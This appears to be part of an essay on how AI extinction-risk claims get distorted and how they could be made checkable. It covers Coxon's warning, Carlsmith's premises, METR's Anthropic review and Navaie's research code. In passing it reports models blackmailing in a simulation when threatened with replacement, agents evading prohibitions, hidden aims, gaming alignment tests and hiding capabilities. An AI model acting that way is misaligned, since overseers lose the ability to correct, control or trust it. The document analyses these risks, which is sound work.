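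He joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack and, according to his lawyer, began seeing a psychiatrist only in February 2026. Years of frightening discussion could have contributed to his breakdown, but people are often ill for a long time before they get treatment, so he may already have been ill when he joined. Psychiatric evidence at a trial might help clarify whether the discussion contributed, as might a fuller record of what he read and when he first thought of violence.

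Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction is not enough to make a person violent. The 27% of voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely represent tens of millions of Americans, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. But the rhetoric could still increase the number of attacks. Suppose that 50 million people hear a warning and that it raises each person's chance of committing an attack from one in 50 million to one in 25 million. The expected number of attacks would rise from one to two. No survey could detect so small a change in individuals, and two or three cases are too few to show whether the overall rate has risen.

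## How a claim of extinction risk should be stated and checked

Even a carefully worded warning can change as other people repeat it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the posts had more than 150 million views.

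Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. NDTV quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10%. He added that today's models carry little risk, and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Hubinger was giving his own probability for the years up to 2036, whereas Coxon had described what developers thought could happen by about 2030.

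### How the warning changed

Journalists and bloggers soon confused "within ten years" with "this decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger had allowed ten years. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, wrote that Hubinger had put extinction at over 10% this decade. If a 10% risk over ten years were constant from year to year, the risk in the roughly four years left in the decade would be about 4%, so paddo would have more than doubled the estimate.

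The headline of Williamson (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, moved the date the other way by putting the longer period inside quotation marks, though the article itself quotes Coxon correctly. Communicate's *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI could ‘kill us all’ by decade’s end* attributed the forecast to Coxon himself, though he had attributed it to AI developers in general. An article in Fortune softened the claim, saying that "some" developers believed AI could "threaten human life". The computer scientist Cal Newport changed the claim most, presenting an estimate as a threat in his headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

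Two weeks after the resignation, the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, urged editors to keep the word "could", because it separates a possible outcome from an inevitable one. He named no outlet that had dropped it. Most of these headlines kept the word but still misled readers about who held the belief, how likely that person thought extinction was, and by when.

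His other advice would have helped more. He wants editors to say near the top of an article what kind of evidence supports an alarming claim, link to the original words, and explain whether a probability is a personal judgement or comes from a model. He also wants them to disclose a speaker's interests without treating these as proof of insincerity. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but Coxon's interests were unusual because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have gained any shares in the company.

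A journalist could have put most of this in one sentence: a researcher who has just left Anthropic says AI's developers believe it could kill everyone by 2030, and a senior colleague personally estimates the chance at more than 10% by 2036.

### A version that someone could check

Davila Montenegro also thinks a forecaster should define the event, state the assumptions and say which observations would change the forecast. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is incomplete by that standard.

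| Part of the claim | What Yudkowsky, Soares or MIRI have said | What a checkable version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Everyone on Earth dies | A statement that losing control, or losing most of humanity, does not count |
| Conditions | Someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" | A test for superintelligence, and examples of techniques different enough to fall outside the claim |
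| Date | None | A time limit that starts when the system exists |
| Probability | "Will die" in the book; "upward of 90%" from MIRI's research leadership | One figure that applies to the stated conditions |
| Steps | Six, without separate probabilities | A probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones are true |
| Observations | Examples of misbehaviour that fit the theory | A list, written in advance, of results that would raise or lower the probability |

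Someone who filled in the first four rows might write: "If anyone builds an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, and trains it much as companies trained AI in 2025, there is a 90% chance that every human will be dead within ten years." The ten-year limit is only an example, and Yudkowsky and Soares might choose another. MIRI's 90% also allows for futures in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence, so its figure for this narrower claim should be higher, if anything.

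People could see such a claim fail, although nobody would be left to confirm it. If humanity was still alive ten years after the system was built, the forecaster would have to admit that something they had given a 10% chance had happened.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focused on extinction instead of global catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They asked readers to treat their scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. They also thought AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level general intelligence, so a claim about superintelligence covers only part of the danger.

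The observations are the hardest part to supply. Each of the six steps needs its own, and some possibilities are:

| Step | Would lower its probability | Would raise its probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass humans | Progress stalls for years while spending keeps growing | AI runs a leading laboratory's research without help |
| It will pursue goals | Very capable agents finish long projects but reliably stop when told to | Agents keep getting round explicit prohibitions |
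| Training will not give it the intended aims | Independent teams repeatedly find and remove aims that others have secretly trained into a model | The same teams fail more often as models improve |
| Other aims conflict with human survival | In simulations, AIs with odd aims leave people what they need even when resources are scarce | They routinely take it |
| It would win | In exercises, people with weaker AIs usually contain a stronger one | The stronger AI wins even when outnumbered |
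| There is no second try | Tests on one generation correctly predict how the next behaves | Safety methods that worked on one generation suddenly fail on the next |

None of these results would settle whether a step in the argument holds, because a simulation can differ from the world and an AI may know that it is in one. But people with opposite views could still agree beforehand on which results should change their minds. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) reviews events from the first year after the book came out, including the spread of AI agents and the attack on Hugging Face. It is easy to find events that fit a theory after they have happened, so readers can score a review like that only against predictions written down earlier.

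Writers should also say where each observation came from. The blackmail that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives occurred in a simulation. Davila Montenegro explains that Anthropic tested 16 models in imaginary companies in 2025, gave them conflicting goals or threatened to replace them, and deliberately limited their harmless options. Such a test can reveal a dangerous mechanism, but it can't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, let alone how likely they are to kill everyone.

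### Multiplying the steps

If each of the six steps is 80% likely, the whole argument has only about a 26% chance of being right. At 95% each, the chance is much higher:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Few people could say whether they are 80% or 95% sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but when six such probabilities are multiplied together, using 95% for each instead of 80% nearly triples the result.

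Yudkowsky objects to multiplying the probabilities of successive stages in this way, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate this way forget to assume, at each stage, that the candidate has survived the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the analyst first believed. He also thinks people hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100% and leave out other routes to the same result.

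He is right that this can produce a badly wrong number. Suppose a woman thinks two possibilities are equally likely. In one, controlling AI is extremely hard and each of the six steps has a 99% chance of being true. In the other, it is manageable and each step has a 61% chance. Her average for each step is 80%, and multiplying the six averages gives 26%. But the chance that all six steps are true is 94% in the first case and about 5% in the second, which average to 50%. Multiplying the averages treats the steps as independent, when they all depend on how hard AI is to control.

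The total risk is higher if AI could also cause extinction in ways the argument doesn't cover. If the argument has a 26% chance of being right, and AI would still have a 10% chance of killing everyone if it were wrong, the overall risk is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.10, or about 33%.

Still, however the steps are linked, an argument that needs all of them is never more probable than the least probable one. A reader who thinks there is only a 40% chance that training will fail to produce the intended aims can't give the full argument more than 40%.

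Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known estimate of this kind in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The estimate covers the period up to 2070 and AI that is highly capable, makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power would help it.

| Carlsmith's premise | His probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
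|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
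| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's report meets most of the requirements for a checkable claim. It gives a date, defines the event and sets a threshold for damage, and it shows that he doubted two premises much more than the rest. The event is a permanent loss of human power, not necessarily extinction, so it would be wrong to report his 5% estimate as the chance of everyone dying.

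The result is also unstable. If Carlsmith had given 60% to the two premises he put at 40%, he would have got almost 12%. A year later, in 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, at least double his original figure.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published their reviews. Soares put the overall risk above 77%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, nearly four million times lower. The reviewers answered questions about the same premises, so a reader can see which premises they disagree on. It is much harder to find the source of disagreement in arguments about whether Yudkowsky is a prophet or a crank.

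### What each kind of check can catch

Reviews like these are only one way to examine a claim, and each way can miss what another would find.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Journal review | Gaps in reasoning and neglected earlier work | Mistakes that a whole field shares; facts that only companies know |
| Commissioned public reviews | The premises that informed readers reject, and how strongly | Objections from people nobody invited |
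| Scored forecasts | Overconfidence about events in the near future | Whether those events lead to extinction |
| Independent evaluators | Company claims that the company's own data don't support | Evidence the company withholds; dangers that no test covers |
| Expert panels | Opinions that one group presents as settled | Events after the panel stops collecting evidence; a minority that turns out to be right |

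Scored forecasts do most to discourage exaggeration. A common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to ten events, only five of which happen, scores

(5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.41.

Someone who had said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but Ajeya Cotra's prediction about hidden operations by AI agents can be checked in February 2027, and the prediction of a superhuman programmer in "AI 2027" can be checked a month later. If Yudkowsky published probabilities for twenty events like these, readers could learn in a year or two how much to trust his confidence. A good score would not prove that he is right about what a superintelligence would do, because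 skill at predicting the next year may not extend to something unprecedented.

Evaluators can see information that other reviewers can't. METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, and agreed with its conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed to be of much use in judging the overall risk. Officials should expect verdicts of this kind and read the reasoning behind them, because a company can be right for reasons it has not given.

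Panels are better at showing how far experts agree. According to Davila Montenegro's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes important gaps in the evidence and wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A journalist can use the report to check a phrase such as "scientists say". But it came out in February, so it could not cover the most relevant incident so far, the attack on Hugging Face five months later.

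### A code for safety research

Navaie, whose small sample of alignment papers contained no outside verification, proposes a code of eight principles that journals, funders and laboratories could adopt. Under it, researchers would:

- register their plans in advance and release code, data and models, unless these are too dangerous to share;
- report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest;
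- claim no more than the evidence supports;
- have at least one independent team try to break any major safety claim;
- keep data and models in stable, documented versions that other people can reuse;
- publish the results of hostile reviews alongside the main paper;
- maintain a list of what they don't know, with estimates of the remaining risk;
- label speculation clearly, and spell out what a claim does and does not imply for decisions.

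Researchers have more duties when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an early idea only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose interests, while someone whose claim will be used to justify releasing a model or making policy has to follow the whole code. Navaie allows researchers to redact material, show it only to vetted outsiders or delay its release, but a committee with an outside member would have to record the reason for secrecy and set a date or condition for reconsidering it.

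Navaie wrote the code for technical research, and parts of it don't apply to *AGI Ruin*, which has no data or model to release. The rest fits well. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, so the strictest rules apply to their claim. They could publish a list of their main uncertainties, invite critics to attack each step, and print the criticisms and their replies together, all without a journal.

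The code sets an even stricter standard for claims that a powerful AI is safe. Navaie argues that people should examine every such claim as though it were false, because a mistake could be irreversible. An official who demands strong evidence from Yudkowsky but accepts a company's assurances has reversed the burden of proof.

Nobody has yet shown that the code improves research, and Navaie calls it a proposal, not a validated intervention. A trial on eight well-known papers tested only whether people could apply the scoring system. A second person scored three of the papers and largely agreed with the first. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but its published scores are about half the maximum in three of the four groups. A hostile reviewer would catch an error like this, so the trial supports the principle of outside checking better than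 it supports the scores.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic gave outsiders unusually good access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

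METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark index gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These findings bear on the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, but they are not direct evidence about whether the result would kill anyone.

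The assessment found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that the public could not have seen. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly already passed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

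Readers had to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and which findings depended on them. But it also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't look for a better one without seeing the material.

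Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, replied with a letter refusing to give the committee the missing information. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The reason for secrecy is plausible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the danger worse. But in the letter White neither gives a date for reconsidering, which Navaie's code would require, nor offers to let the committee read the evidence in confidence.

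The same finding can also quickly lose its caveats when people repeat it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a "naive extrapolation" put AI less than a year from fully improving itself, and he listed several ways the extrapolation could fail. Anyone who repeats the date without those caveats turns an uncertain estimate of speed into a deadline, much as people did with Coxon's warning.

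More access to data would not be enough, because evaluators need a precise claim to check just as much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about audits too soon, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to seize control. A model may pass an alignment test because its training taught it to do well on that test.

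### Acting before the evidence is settled

Officials can't wait until all these checks agree, because the decisive evidence may come too late to act on. Teige (2026) argues in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that demanding certainty about the date and form of a catastrophe sets "an impossible standard of proof". Slow checks also fall further behind than they used to. If METR is right about the pace, AI now advances as much during a two-year review as it once did in four years.

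Governments often prepare for events whose probability nobody knows. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. No insurer could pay out after human extinction, but if insurers priced a large cyberattack or an escaped AI, officials would still learn which companies' practices looked dangerous.

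Even a small probability of extinction can justify a large effort to reduce it. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later. So an official who thinks MIRI's 90% estimate is absurd may still have good reason to act.

However, the same arithmetic applies to the harm a policy might do. Suppose that a worldwide ban cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but that enforcing it with airstrikes raised the chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people. The ban would stop saving lives on average once it raised the chance of war by four percentage points. Supporters of a ban therefore need a careful estimate of that danger too, not just the claim that everyone will die without a ban.

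It makes sense to require less evidence for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. Davila Montenegro thinks independent evaluation and limits on what AI may do without permission can begin before anyone has a precise probability of extinction, as long as someone tests whether they work. Companies could start reporting serious incidents and giving evaluators access now, and governments could build the ability to halt training without yet using it. A permanent worldwide halt needs stronger evidence, though not certainty.

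Officials can also decide in advance what evidence would make them tighten or relax the rules. A legislature might require a pause in training if two independent evaluators found that agents could maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and might relax the rules if safety tests correctly predicted the behaviour of several new generations of models. Yudkowsky would probably say the pause would come too late, because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to hide what it can do. To allow for that, the legislature could set the trigger well below the level of capability it fears and require companies to prove that their models are still below the trigger.
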